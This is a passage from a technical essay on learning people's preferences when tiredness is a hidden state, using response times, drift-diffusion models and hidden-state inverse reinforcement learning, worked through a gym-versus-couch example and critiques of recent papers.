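where $B$ is a continuous random walk whose variance grows by 1 per unit of time. The *drift* $v$ is the average rate at which evidence builds up in favor of the gym. The person chooses the gym when the evidence reaches a *boundary* $b$ and the couch when it reaches $-b$, so a higher boundary means a more cautious decision. The model gives

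$$P(\text{gym}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-2bv)}, \qquad \text{mean time} = \frac{b}{v}\tanh(bv)$$

with a mean time of $b^2$ if the drift is zero. The log-odds of choosing the gym are $2bv$, so choices reveal only the product of drift and boundary. This matches the Boltzmann model if the drift is half the difference in value and the boundary equals β.

| | Drift $v$ | Boundary $b$ | Chooses the gym | Mean time |
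|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Tired, with a lower drift | 0.25 | 1 | 62% | 0.98 |
| Tired, with a lower boundary | 1 | 0.25 | 62% | 0.06 |

If one unit of time is 10 seconds, the rested person answers in 7.6 seconds on average. When tired, they average 9.8 seconds if their drift has fallen and 0.6 seconds if their boundary has fallen. A single response time is usually enough to tell which has fallen, because a cutoff of 2 seconds would misclassify only about 5% of decisions made with reduced drift and 2% of those made with a reduced boundary.

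To recover both numbers, the observer scores each gym choice as 1 and each couch choice as −1. The average score divided by the mean time equals $v/b$. In the last row, that is 0.245 / 0.061, or 4. Half the log-odds equals $bv$, which is 0.25, so the drift $v$ must be 1 and the boundary $b$ must be 0.25. This person values the gym as much as ever but decides with less evidence, as people did in the experiments on very effortful tasks described earlier.

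A lower drift is harder to interpret. The person may want the gym less, find exercise more of an effort, or have trouble bringing its benefits to mind, and decision time alone can't distinguish these explanations. Even a lower boundary doesn't always reflect a loss of capacity, because someone who doesn't much care how the evening turns out has good reason to decide quickly.

### When haste looks like enthusiasm

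Most methods that learn preferences from response times treat a fast answer as a sign of a strong preference. *ResponseRank* (2025) takes this approach to training reward models. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also takes this approach, and shows that response times help most when choices are nearly certain. For example, someone who values the gym 6 units more than the couch goes 99.8% of the time, and someone who values it 8 units more goes 99.97%. Telling these people apart would take about 4,800 choices from each, but only about 60 response times.

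*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) presents a method that makes such estimates less sensitive to errors in predicted decision times. The method starts with a rough estimate of the person's preferences, then uses it to correct for the gap between actual and predicted times. If the predicted time for the rested gym-goer is 10% too high, dividing the average score by that time underestimates the drift by 9%. With the correction, the error is about 1%, even if the initial estimate of the drift was 10% too low.

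These methods worked well in simulations, but the drift-diffusion model generated the simulated answers. Li and colleagues fitted the model to participants in three real datasets and then simulated their choices and response times. Sawarni and colleagues simulated people comparing images, with their true preferences set by an existing scoring model. These tests show what response times add when people behave as the drift-diffusion model assumes.

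Fatigue can violate the assumption that the boundary stays the same. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) fixes the boundary at one half for everyone. Suppose the gym-goer is hasty when tired, as in the last row of the table, and the observer divides the average score by the mean time while assuming a boundary of 1.

| | Value inferred from choices | Value inferred with response times | True value |
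|---|---|---|---|
| Tired 10% of the time | 1.77 | 2.05 | 2 |
| Tired 90% of the time | 0.61 | 4.52 | 2 |

The mostly tired person, who previously seemed to care least about exercise, now seems to care more than twice as much as the mostly rested one. Recording response times but keeping the boundary fixed has produced a larger error in the opposite direction. A fixed boundary would be harmless if the observer only wanted to rank one person's options in one state, because changing the boundary rescales all the values by the same factor.

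The recorded time also includes reading the question and tapping the screen. Li and colleagues found that ignoring this *non-decision time* made little difference in their simulations, which tested whether the method found the person's favorite option. It matters more when an observer compares states. If reading and tapping take 1 second and the observer counts it as decision time, the gym appears to be worth 1.9 units on rested evenings but only 1.2 on hasty ones. Li and colleagues also warn that response times may be unreliable when crowd workers' attention wanders. If a gym-goer put the phone down to stir a pot, the long response time would make them look very undecided.

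### Response times without a model of the noise

The Boltzmann model assumes that random influences on a choice are symmetric, which can reverse its conclusion about which option a person values more on average. The 2018 working version of *Time Will Tell* describes someone choosing between a sure payment of 1 and a one-in-twenty chance of winning 20. Their attitude to risk varies, and they take the sure payment 60% of the time. But they value the gamble slightly more on average, because they strongly prefer it on the occasions when they choose it.

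In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) proved that response times can make the symmetry assumption unnecessary. Their test counts only the choices a person made within a given time limit. If the person chose the gym at least as often as the couch under every possible limit, they value the gym at least as much on average, whatever the shape of the noise. The proof assumes that people decide faster when their preference at the moment of choice is stronger.

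Suppose the gym-goer chooses the gym on 62 of 100 tired evenings, but of the 30 choices they make within three seconds, 20 are for the couch and 10 are for the gym. The quick couch choices may reflect a strong desire to stay home, so choosing the gym more often doesn't show that they value it more.

The observer has to run this test separately on tired and rested evenings. Someone might be tired and hasty on 85% of evenings, with a drift of 1 and a boundary of 0.25. On the other 15%, they decide carefully and strongly oppose going, with a drift of −6 and a boundary of 1. They go on 53% of evenings, and they choose the gym more often than the couch under every time limit because their hasty choices, which favor the gym, come first. Yet their average drift is −0.05, slightly in favor of the couch.

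With symmetric noise, response times can also reveal preferences between options the person never compared. Someone who chooses the gym over the couch slowly but over the cinema quickly probably prefers the couch to the cinema. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues worked out that the observer should compare the $(1-p)/p$ percentile of the response times for gym choices in each pair, where $p$ is the probability of choosing the gym in that pair. If the person picks the gym 80% of the time, that is the 25th percentile.

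### Averaging over people who each answer once

Chatbot developers often collect ratings from many anonymous people, so they can't fit a model to each person. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses response times to estimate the average preference of such a group, even when each person makes only one choice.

Echenique and colleagues' estimator counts each choice as positive or negative and weights it by a function of its response time. For quick answers, the weight is approximately $b/t - 1/b$. With a boundary of 1, an answer after 0.25 units of time has a weight of 3, an answer after 0.5 has a weight of 1, and an answer after 2 has a weight near 0. They proved that the average of these weighted choices is an unbiased estimate of the average drift, no matter how the drifts vary.

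The weighted estimator corrects the averaging error described earlier. For the person whose value for the gym alternates between 3 and 1, an observer who sees only choices infers 1.67 instead of the true average of 2. Dividing the average score by the mean time raises the estimate to 1.79, and the weighted estimator gives 2.

The weights depend on the boundary, which Echenique and colleagues estimate from the same response times. They use the fact that, for large $\lambda$,

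$$b \approx -\frac{\log\left(\text{average of } e^{-\lambda t}\right)}{\sqrt{2\lambda}}$$

A large $\lambda$ makes $e^{-\lambda t}$ tiny for all but the fastest answers, so those answers determine the estimate. The final method combines two values of $\lambda$ to reduce the error.

In simulations with varied preferences, the usual choice-only method stopped improving as the sample grew because it was converging on the wrong answer. The new estimator's error kept shrinking, and it was only moderately larger when the boundary had to be estimated.

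Echenique and colleagues also used 13,793 real decisions by 98 people, who chose between a smaller reward today and a reward of 10 after a delay of up to a year. They took random samples of the choices without names and tried to recover the group's average sensitivity to money and delay. With 5,000 choices, the cosine similarity to the target was about 0.998 with response times and 0.993 or 0.994 without, which is an error of about 4 degrees instead of 6 or 7. Response times therefore helped, but only slightly. The experiment shows that the method can work without names. Because the target was itself an average of Boltzmann estimates from each person's choices, the experiment doesn't test whether those estimates captured what people wanted.

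The method assumes that everyone has the same boundary. An appendix to the paper proves that when boundaries differ, the basic estimate converges to the lowest one. This is a serious problem if some raters are tired and hasty. Suppose every rater has a drift of 1, but 10% of the answers come from raters with a boundary of 0.25 and the rest from raters with a boundary of 1. The estimated boundary approaches 0.25, and the weights for that boundary give the careful answers almost no influence. The estimated average drift is then about 0.1 instead of 1.

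Echenique and colleagues suggest estimating a separate boundary for each group when the differences follow a recorded variable, such as the type of task. Time since the rater's last break could also define the groups, if it separates tired raters from rested ones fairly well.

### Varying the stakes and adding load

Varying the stakes makes response times more informative. The earlier comparison of treats and films could separate noise from effort cost, and response times further divide the noise explanation into haste and poorer processing. The table shows the mean decision time under each explanation as the observer varies the gym's advantage for a rested person.

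| Gym's advantage when rested | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Tired, deciding in haste | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Tired, with poorer processing | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Tired, with a higher effort cost | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.68 |

Poorer processing divides every drift by 4, so all decisions are slow. A higher effort penalty subtracts 0.75 from every drift, so a good treat makes the decision easier and faster. The observer still can't distinguish poorer processing from caring a quarter as much about everything.

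Cognitive load gives some indirect evidence on that question. On randomly chosen evenings, the app could ask the person to remember eight digits while answering. Load probably interferes with thinking more than it changes what people want. If it flattens response times the way tiredness does, poorer processing becomes a more plausible explanation for the effect of tiredness too. This wouldn't be proof, since different causes can have the same effect.

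### Measuring tiredness and assigning rest

The simplest way to learn on which evenings a person was tired is to ask them. Ratings can track fatigue well over short periods, as they did in the grip experiments. But the person has to rate their tiredness before they choose, so that the choice doesn't influence the rating.

Errors in the ratings make tiredness look less important than it is. Suppose the person is tired half the time and mislabels 20% of tired evenings and 20% of rested ones. They go to the gym on 67% of the evenings they label tired and 83% of those they label rested. The difference is 16 percentage points instead of the true 26, and the gap in log-odds falls from 1.5 to 0.85.

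Physiological measures don't rely on the person's judgment, but they also respond to things other than fatigue. Pupils widen with mental effort and in dim light, and heart rate changes with caffeine and exercise. These measures are also less convenient than a rating, since measuring pupils reliably takes a camera and steady lighting.

An observer can check several imperfect measures of tiredness against each other. If tiredness has two levels, then a tiredness rating, a pupil measurement and the person's choice of whether to go to the gym are enough to estimate how often each measure is wrong and how often the person goes in each state. This works only if the errors are unrelated, which would not be true if a bad mood both raised the tiredness rating and kept the person at home.

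None of these measures shows that tiredness caused a missed session. To test this, the observer can randomize rest, for example by having the person finish work early on days chosen by coin flip. If early finishes reduce the chance of being tired from 90% to 30%, attendance should rise from 65% to 80%. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 125 evenings with an early finish and 125 without, or a little over eight months. As with the random breaks considered earlier, the early finish must not affect attendance in any other way.

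Observing one person repeatedly makes all of this easier, because lasting differences between people can't then be mistaken for effects of fatigue. But the person's goals have to stay the same throughout the study. Over eight months, the person might injure a knee, make friends at the gym or lose interest. Asking many questions in one sitting avoids that problem, but the questions may tire the person.

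### Questions that direct attention

People's choices sometimes fail to reflect something they care about because they weren't thinking about it. A tired gym-goer may overlook part of the later benefit of exercise. Eye tracking can show what a person paid attention to. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning*, recorded how long 30 people looked at each feature of competing phone contracts, and treated a longer look as a sign that the feature mattered more. But a short look from a tired person could mean either that they don't care about the feature or that they have stopped reading carefully.

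Asking about the neglected feature is more direct. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) presents a method for robots that learn from human demonstrations. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee might keep the mug away from a laptop but forget to keep it away from a person. The method uses an existing technique to detect neglected features. It then keeps what the robot learned about the other features, discards its conclusions about the neglected ones, and chooses questions that will supply the missing information. The robot also tells the person which feature to focus on.

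The method gives each feature its own consistency parameter. With $w_l$ for how much the person cares about feature $l$ and $\phi_l$ for how much of it an option has, the probability of choosing option A is proportional to

$$\exp\left(\sum_l \beta_l\, w_l\, \phi_l(A)\right)$$

Setting $\beta_l$ to zero means that the person ignored the feature when answering, whatever its importance to them.

In simulations, the improved starting point increased the quality of the robot's best-ranked movements by 13.0% after five questions, compared with standard questioning. In a study with 12 people, the starting point and the explanations each helped the robot recover the right goals, and combining them helped more. The explanations also reduced perceived workload. Merker and colleagues told participants which goals to pursue so that they could check the goals the robot inferred, but this means the study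 didn't test how well the method uncovers people's own goals.

When people's attention is directed to one feature, their answers reveal little about how to balance it against the others. One participant wasn't "sure how much to prioritize" the named feature. In some simulations, the explanations eventually made the results worse. The method also assumes that people consider only the feature they are told about, without measuring whether they do.

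The app could sometimes tell the gym-goer to "think about how you'll feel tomorrow" before asking. If the tired person had overlooked part of the benefit, the reminder should raise attendance from 62% toward 88%. If they had considered the benefit and cared less about it, attendance should stay about the same. But a reminder can also persuade, so the app should include a version that mentions how pleasant the couch is. If each version pushes the person toward what it mentions, even on rested evenings, the observer is measuring suggestibility as well as forgotten benefits.

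### A small study for the gym example

A study of one person could combine these methods over 120 evenings, or about four months:

1. On half the afternoons, chosen at random, the person finishes work early.
2. At 6 p.m., the app asks for a tiredness rating from 0 to 10, then gives a few simple prompts such as "tap left" to measure non-decision time.
3. The app reveals one of three randomly chosen offers: the usual choice, a treat at the gym, or a good film at home. The person doesn't know which offer is coming, so they can't decide in advance.
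4. The app records the answer and the response time, and later whether the person actually went.

If finishing early reduces the chance of tiredness from 90% to 30%, the study will include about 72 tired evenings, or 24 with each offer. Distinguishing pure noise from pure effort cost takes only about 17 evenings with the film, and the response times should quickly show whether any noise comes from haste. Measuring the overall effect of finishing early would require a study about twice as long.

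These numbers assume the large fatigue effect in the running example. The 2025 laboratory experiment suggests a smaller effect, a fall of 0.6 in the log-odds. With that effect, telling noise from effort cost would take about 90 tired evenings with the film, or 15 months at the same rate. Recruiting several people would be faster, but the observer would have to assume that fatigue affects them similarly.

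## Fitting models in which the hidden state changes the goal

In the study described above, the observer gets a tiredness rating every evening. Most records of behavior contain no measure of the hidden state, so the observer has to estimate both the hidden states and the goals from the person's choices. The most developed methods model the person as having a separate reward function for each hidden state and moving between states over time.

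### One reward function per state

Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, present one such method, hierarchical inverse Q-learning. Let $\Pi_i$ be the chance that a record begins in state $i$, and $\Lambda_{ij}$ the chance of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ between one choice and the next. In each state the person follows the Boltzmann policy $\pi_i$ for that state's reward function, with β fixed at 1. The probability of a sequence of states $z_1, \dots, z_n$ together with the actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$ is

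$$\Pi_{z_1}\,\pi_{z_1}(a_1)\,\prod_{t=2}^{n}\Lambda_{z_{t-1}z_t}\,\pi_{z_t}(a_t)$$

The observer knows neither the hidden states nor the reward functions, so the method estimates both by *expectation-maximization*. It starts with a guess, then alternates between working out the likely states from the current reward functions and using those likely states to refit each reward function separately.

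### Estimating the state

Suppose the observer's current guess is that the gym-goer attends on 88% of rested evenings and 62% of tired ones, has a 0.30 chance of being tired on the first evening, and stays in the same state from one evening to the next with probability 0.9. The person then skips a session. A tired person skips 38% of the time and a rested one 12%, so the chance that they were tired rises to

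$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.38}{0.30 \times 0.38 + 0.70 \times 0.12} = 0.58$$

Before the second evening, the observer allows for a change of state, which lowers the probability from 0.58 to 0.58 × 0.9 + 0.42 × 0.1 = 0.56. A second skipped session raises it to 0.80.

Later evenings also give evidence about the person's state on earlier ones. If the person was probably tired on Tuesday, and states tend to last, they were probably tired on Monday too. The method therefore makes one pass forward through the record and one pass backward, then combines them. The table shows the result when the person skips two sessions and goes to the third.

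| Evening | Choice | Chance of being tired, from evenings so far | Chance of being tired, from all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Couch | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| 2 | Couch | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 3 | Gym | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The same calculation can include any other evidence about the state. If the person had also reported being tired on the first evening, and such reports are right 80% of the time in either state, that evening's first estimate would be 0.84 instead of 0.58.

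### Refitting the goals

Next, the observer refits each reward function, weighting each evening by the probability that the person was in that state. The tired weights above add up to 2.15, of which 0.67 comes from the evening at the gym, so estimated attendance when tired is 31%. The same calculation for the rested state gives 39%. Three evenings are far too few to learn from, but with a long enough record the two rates would move further apart. The observer also re-estimates how long states last, then repeats the process from the first step until the estimates stop changing.

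With enough data and a good starting guess, the loop would find that the gym is worth 2 units more than the couch in one state and 0.5 in the other. It would produce the same pair of numbers for a mostly tired person and a mostly rested one, so the tired person would no longer look less keen on exercise.

When choices have later consequences, the method also assumes that people in each state plan as if that state's reward function were permanent. In the model, a gym-goer who is tired tonight plans as if they will be tired every later evening. Someone who puts off exercise because they expect to feel better tomorrow would therefore appear to care less about it than they do.

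### Do goals drift or switch?

The main test of these methods uses data from mice that explored a maze with 127 locations in the dark for seven hours. Ten of the mice were thirsty and could find water at one dead end. Another ten had not been deprived of water, and their maze had no water port.

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, let goals drift instead of switching. The reward for being at location $s$ at time $t$ is a weighted sum of a few fixed "goal maps":

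$$r_t(s) = \sum_k \alpha_{k,t}\,u_k(s)$$

Each map $u_k$ assigns a reward to every location, and its weight $\alpha_{k,t}$ changes a little at each step. For the thirsty mice, the method found a map centered on the water and a "home" map centered on the exit. The water map had more weight at first, but the home map overtook it after about six seconds. The other mice had a home map and an "explore" map. In both groups, the model with changing weights predicted held-out trips much better than models with one fixed reward function.

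The weights vary with the time since a trip began, in the same way for every trip, so Ashwood and colleagues first had to select trips that resembled each other. A similar model could capture a gym-goer who gets more tired from Monday to Friday every week, but it would do badly with someone who is tired on random days.

Zhu and colleagues' switching model predicted the same trips better, and they conclude that goals change in steps. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because part of the model's advantage came from a better way of fitting rewards. In their simulations, the switching method performed better even when both methods had only one goal and nothing could switch or drift. They also designed the simulated animal to change goals in steps. Tiredness may well build up gradually, as it did in the grip experiment, and researchers have continued to develop gradual models. For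 example, *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (Wang, Ke and colleagues, 2025) describes behavior as a changing mixture of shared patterns.

Without some limit on how goals change, an observer can't determine them from the data. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, explain that letting rewards vary over time adds a new ambiguity at every step. Suppose going to the gym makes a person fitter the next day. The observer could attribute Monday's visit to enjoying exercise and Tuesday's to wanting to be fit, even if the person's behavior and goals were the same on both days.

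Shehab and colleagues resolve this by choosing the explanation with the fewest switches. Their algorithm starts at the end of the record and extends a single reward function backward until that function can no longer explain the behavior, then starts a new one. They prove that this method gives the smallest possible number of switches. The rule is sensible if goals rarely change, but a person who gets tired several times a week would still seem to change goals several times a week.

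### Adding history

In the model of Zhu and colleagues, the chance of switching depends only on the current hidden state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called SWIRL, in which the chance of switching can also depend on where the animal is, and the reward can depend on where it has just been.

Both additions matter in the maze because the port gave water at most once every 90 seconds, so a mouse that had just drunk gained nothing by staying. SWIRL found water, home and explore states. In the explore state, the fitted reward for a mouse already at the port was 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying, on a scale from 0 to 1. SWIRL also handled much longer records than the earlier methods, with 238 sequences of 500 steps each. In a simulated maze with known goals, only the version with both additions recovered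 the rewards accurately.

For the gym-goer, the first addition would let a long workday raise the chance of becoming tired. If hours at work affect the chance of tiredness but not the value of the gym, the exclusion restriction described earlier holds, and the observer has a reason to call the hidden state tiredness. The second addition, a history-dependent reward, is riskier. Someone who exercised yesterday may be less likely to go today because their legs are sore or because they feel they have done enough, and this reward would treat both as a change in what they want.

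Fatigue can also depend on more history than a short window includes. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) replaces the table of switching probabilities with a small recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of everything that has happened so far. The paper tests this model, PRISM, on a simulated agent with a hidden frustration counter. The counter rises by one each time the agent hits a barrier, and each point adds 15 percentage points to the agent's chance of giving up, to a maximum of 90%. A similar counter would be a reasonable first model of fatigue building up over a day.

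PRISM predicted the agent's behavior best, but it recovered the goals only slightly better than hierarchical inverse Q-learning. Its error was 2.40 for the original goal and 5.60 for the goal of giving up, compared with 2.51 and 6.12. These gaps are no larger than the variation between test runs. A model with only one reward function did better than both on the original goal, with an error of 2.06, but worse on the goal of giving up.

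On the mouse maze, PRISM's average log-likelihood per move was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL. This means PRISM typically gave the mouse's actual move a probability of about 52%, while SWIRL gave it about 48%. But the input to PRISM's network at each step includes the move the mouse made at that step. If Sheng and colleagues computed the score from the network's output for the same step, PRISM was given the move it was supposed to predict, and the comparison with SWIRL would not be fair.

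### Tests on people

Most of the evidence comes from mice, but *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hausladen, Engel and Schubert, 2026) applied hierarchical inverse Q-learning to 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people. They played a repeated game in which each player decided how much money to put into a shared pot. The group earned most if everyone contributed, but each player earned more by holding back.

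Hausladen and colleagues first grouped players whose contributions followed a similar pattern, even if the rises and falls came in different rounds. They then fitted a model in which players switch between a cooperative and a selfish intention. Some players consistently cooperated or consistently held back, but 21.4% were "Switchers" who often switched between the two.

Earlier studies had left between 16% and 32% of players in residual groups with labels such as "confused". Some Switchers may be confused too, with one steady goal and a low β. The paper recommends patience when a Switcher stops contributing, since they often start again. This advice still applies if the Switcher is confused, because patience is also the right response to a mistake.

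Sheng and colleagues also used data from people operating a robot arm remotely. With four hidden states, PRISM divided the recordings into approaching an object, gripping it, carrying it and making small adjustments. These are stages of a task, so the result shows that the method can segment human behavior but provides little evidence about whether it can detect a change in the operator's internal state.

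### When tiredness looks like a goal

These models can represent the gym-goer's tiredness only as a new set of goals. Even if tiredness only adds noise to the person's choices, the fitted model assigns the gym a value of 0.5 units on tired evenings instead of 2, and the scheduling assistant wrongly leaves the phone call where it is.

Ashwood and colleagues explain that their model needs no separate parameter for choice consistency because larger weights on the goal maps make choices more predictable and smaller weights make them more random. A mouse whose choices became noisier would therefore look like one that cared less about both water and home. SWIRL has a separate consistency parameter, but Ke and colleagues set it in advance to the same value in every state. When they tried several values, those that made choices more consistent worked better for some hidden states in the maze. This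 hints that consistency differs between states, in which case using a single value makes that difference appear as a difference in the inferred rewards.

Zhu and colleagues called the state in which mice head for the exit "tired", but no one measured how tired the mice were. Ke and colleagues put the length of these trips at about 20 steps, or about 20 seconds, and each mouse made over a hundred trips in a night. A thirsty mouse that turns for home within seconds has probably just had a drink rather than become tired.

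Another of Zhu and colleagues' experiments comes closer to a loss of capacity. Nine thirsty mice chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water, and the working spout changed from time to time. The fitted model had three states. In one, the mice stayed after a success, switched after a failure and chose correctly 86% of the time. In the "disengaged" state, they still tended to stay after a success but chose at random after a failure. A failure meant the water was at the other spout, so this looks more like failing to use information than like wanting something else, though a mouse that had drunk enough might also stop trying. Lowering β for every choice wouldn't reproduce the pattern, because it would make choices after a success more random too.

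Ke and colleagues also studied mice wandering around an empty arena, where the animals tend to slow down over time. Two of the five fitted reward functions became more common later in the recordings, and both strongly reward pausing. The mice may have wanted to rest, or moving may have become harder. The correlations between fitted reward and dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward, are too mixed to decide between these explanations. They were 0.18 and 0.27 for the two functions that reward pausing, and 0.04, 0.40 and 0.48 for the others.

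The models can still serve their original purpose. A neuroscientist dividing a night of behavior into phases may not care whether a phase reflects a goal or a limitation, but an assistant acting on someone's behalf has to distinguish the two.

### Keeping the goal fixed

The same likelihood can describe a person whose goals stay the same. Only the policy in each state has to change:

| Version | Probability of choosing $a$ in state $z$ is proportional to |
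|---|---|
| Separate goals | $\exp(V_z(a))$ |
| Shared goals, with consistency that varies | $\exp(\beta_z V(a))$ |
| Shared goals, with an effort cost that varies | $\exp(V(a) - c_z(a))$ |

Here $c_z(a)$ is the extra effort that action $a$ takes in state $z$. To fix the scale, the observer sets β to 1 and the extra effort to 0 in the rested state. The state estimate works as before, since it depends only on the probability of each choice in each state. In the refitting step, however, the observer can no longer fit each state separately, because tired and rested evenings now both carry information about the same values.

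The usual choice between gym and couch can't separate these versions, but the three offers from the study can:

| Version | Numbers needed to describe the choices | Fits if tiredness adds noise | Fits if tiredness adds effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate goals | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Shared goals, varying consistency | 4 | Yes | No |
| Shared goals, varying effort cost | 4 | No | Yes |

The version with separate goals can match any pattern, so it always fits the record at least as well as the others. A fair comparison has to penalize its extra parameters. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) does this with the formula $k \ln n - 2 \ln L$, where $k$ is the number of fitted parameters, $n$ is the number of choices and $L$ is the likelihood. Lower scores are better. Over 300 evenings, two extra parameters add 11.4 points to the score, and if they aren't needed, the improvement in fit typically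 subtracts only about 2. A correct shared-goal version should therefore score around 9 points lower.

If the version with varying consistency scored better than the version with varying effort, that would be informative, because the two have the same number of parameters and make different predictions about the film. A better score for shared goals than for separate goals would show less. It would mean that the observer can describe the tired choices without new goals, but explanations that no choice data can separate, such as a stronger aversion to effort and a stronger wish to rest, would still score the same.

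If a model with separate goals does better, that doesn't prove that the person's goals change. The observer could first let both consistency and effort cost vary, which takes five parameters. Separate goals can then do better only if the log-odds for the three offers, plotted tired against rested, don't fall on a straight line. A new goal could cause that, but so could a limit on how far ahead a tired person plans. How well a model predicts choices is also a poor guide to whether the goals it infers are right.

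### How many states, and where to start

The observer has to choose the number of hidden states, and researchers studying the same maze have chosen differently. Zhu and colleagues used BIC and chose two for each group of mice. Ke and colleagues found that prediction improved up to four states, but they reported three because the fourth only split "explore" into two similar states. Sheng and colleagues also reported three, although PRISM's score on held-out data kept rising through six states, by less each time. On the robot data, five or more states produced very short segments with no clear meaning. The number of goals a mouse seems to have therefore depends partly on how many states researchers find easy to interpret.

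Data from a single gym-goer may not support a model with two hidden states. A one-state model has one parameter, the attendance rate, while a two-state model has five: two attendance rates, two switching probabilities and a starting probability. If the person is tired half the time and each state persists to the next evening with probability 0.9, model selection by BIC would usually favor the one-state model until the record covered more than 2,000 evenings. Recording tiredness ratings or response times would greatly reduce the number of evenings needed, because each evening would provide more information about the hidden state.

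The fitting loop can also stop at the wrong answer. Each round of expectation-maximization improves the fit or leaves it unchanged, so the loop can settle on a solution that is better than its neighbors but far from the best. The simplest way for it to get stuck is to start with a guess in which both states have the same reward function and are equally likely. Skipping a session then gives no evidence about which state the person is in, so every evening counts half toward each state, and refitting gives both states the same attendance rate again.

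The usual remedy is to run the loop from several random starting points and keep the best result. Zhu and colleagues used ten, but they chose the best run by its score on the test data, which should play no part in choosing the model. This makes their reported scores slightly too favorable. An observer with even a few weeks of tiredness ratings could use them to set one of the starting points, which would make the loop more likely to find tiredness than some other state, such as being on a two-week holiday.

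## Fitting models in which the hidden state limits planning or skill

A model can also keep the person's goals the same in every state and let the hidden state limit how well they pursue them. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) was an early step in this direction. Its method infers what people want together with their false beliefs and how they discount the future.

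### Inferring preferences and biases together

Their examples use a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Alice takes the shortest route to the café, but passes a donut store just before she arrives and goes in. She could have reached the other branch sooner if she had wanted donuts all along. A model that allows only random error can explain this route only by treating part of it as a mistake. The new model can also explain it by treating Alice as naive in the sense used earlier, meaning that she preferred the café when she set out and didn't foresee how tempting the donuts would be up close.

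Each candidate explanation $\theta$ combines a utility for each restaurant, a belief about which ones are open, a hyperbolic discount rate, a type (naive, sophisticated or not discounting at all) and a level of choice consistency. The observer works out how probable each combination makes the observed route $a$, then applies Bayes' rule:

$$P(\theta \mid a) \propto P(a \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

Fitting these models gives several possible explanations for the same behavior. For example, someone who takes a longer route to the café, past a closed noodle shop, may be avoiding the donuts on the shorter route, or may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed.

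Evans and colleagues compared the method's inferences with people's judgments. In one test, a person eats donuts in two episodes out of three, and the model still gives a 59% probability that they prefer the café. A version of the model without time inconsistency infers that they prefer donuts. Of 50 people who saw the same episodes, 54% chose the café. This is weak support for the model, because sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of about 40% to 68%.

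The other two tests are more convincing. When 120 people rated explanations for routes like Alice's, they gave the highest ratings to those in which the person gave in to temptation or avoided it. When another 71 people wrote their own explanations, the three most common kinds were also the three that the model scored highest. But the model and the onlookers could agree and both be wrong about the person, and Evans and colleagues call for a better standard.

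### A hidden planning budget

The discount rate in that model is a lasting trait. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, let the limit change from one choice to the next. In their model, people plan toward a goal, but the planning stops after a hidden number of steps, the *budget*. Before each choice, person $i$ draws a budget $m$ from their own distribution $p_i(m)$, then acts on whatever the planning has produced so far:

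$$P_i(a \mid s) = \sum_m p_i(m)\,\pi(a \mid s;\, R,\, m)$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s; R, m)$ is the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$ after $m$ steps of planning with reward function $R$. The observer never sees $m$, so the likelihood sums over every possible budget. Fitting the model means finding the rewards and budget distributions that make the recorded actions most probable.

The sum takes little computation with an *anytime algorithm*, which can stop at any step with a usable answer and builds each answer from the previous one, so a single planning run covers every budget. A run of 20 steps also produces the answers for budgets of 1, 2, 5 and 10, whereas five separate runs would take 38 steps.

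Jacob and colleagues first tested their model on synthetic data from five simulated agents in a maze with five exits of different value. Each agent had a budget of 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves to look ahead. It estimated how promising each position within reach was and usually moved toward the best one. The fitted model recovered the five budgets almost perfectly, while fitting a Boltzmann model showed no significant differences between the agents. On new positions, the budget model predicted 44% of moves correctly and the Boltzmann model 20%.

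Those figures make the method look better than it is, because the simulated agents planned exactly as the model assumes. The Boltzmann model was also a weak baseline, since random guessing among the four directions would be right about 25% of the time. Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to the inferred rewards, so the method recovered capacity better than goals.

### Why a short budget doesn't look like noise

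Suppose the gym-goer plans over three steps: the workout, the rest of the evening, and tomorrow. The workout still takes 1.5 units of effort and brings 3.5 units of benefit, 2 later in the evening and 1.5 tomorrow. With a planning budget of three steps, the person goes 88% of the time. With a budget of two, they leave out tomorrow's benefit and go 62% of the time, as in the earlier example of shallow planning.

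Suppose the person can also choose between two classes with the same cost and total benefit. The benefit of a dance class comes entirely that evening, and the benefit of a back-strengthening class comes entirely the next day. Someone with a two-step budget counts the cost of the back class but none of its benefit, so its advantage over the couch is −1.5.

| | Dance class | Usual workout | Back class |
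|---|---|---|---|
| Rested, three steps | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Tired, with more noise | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Tired, with a higher effort cost | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Tired, two steps | 88% | 62% | 18% |

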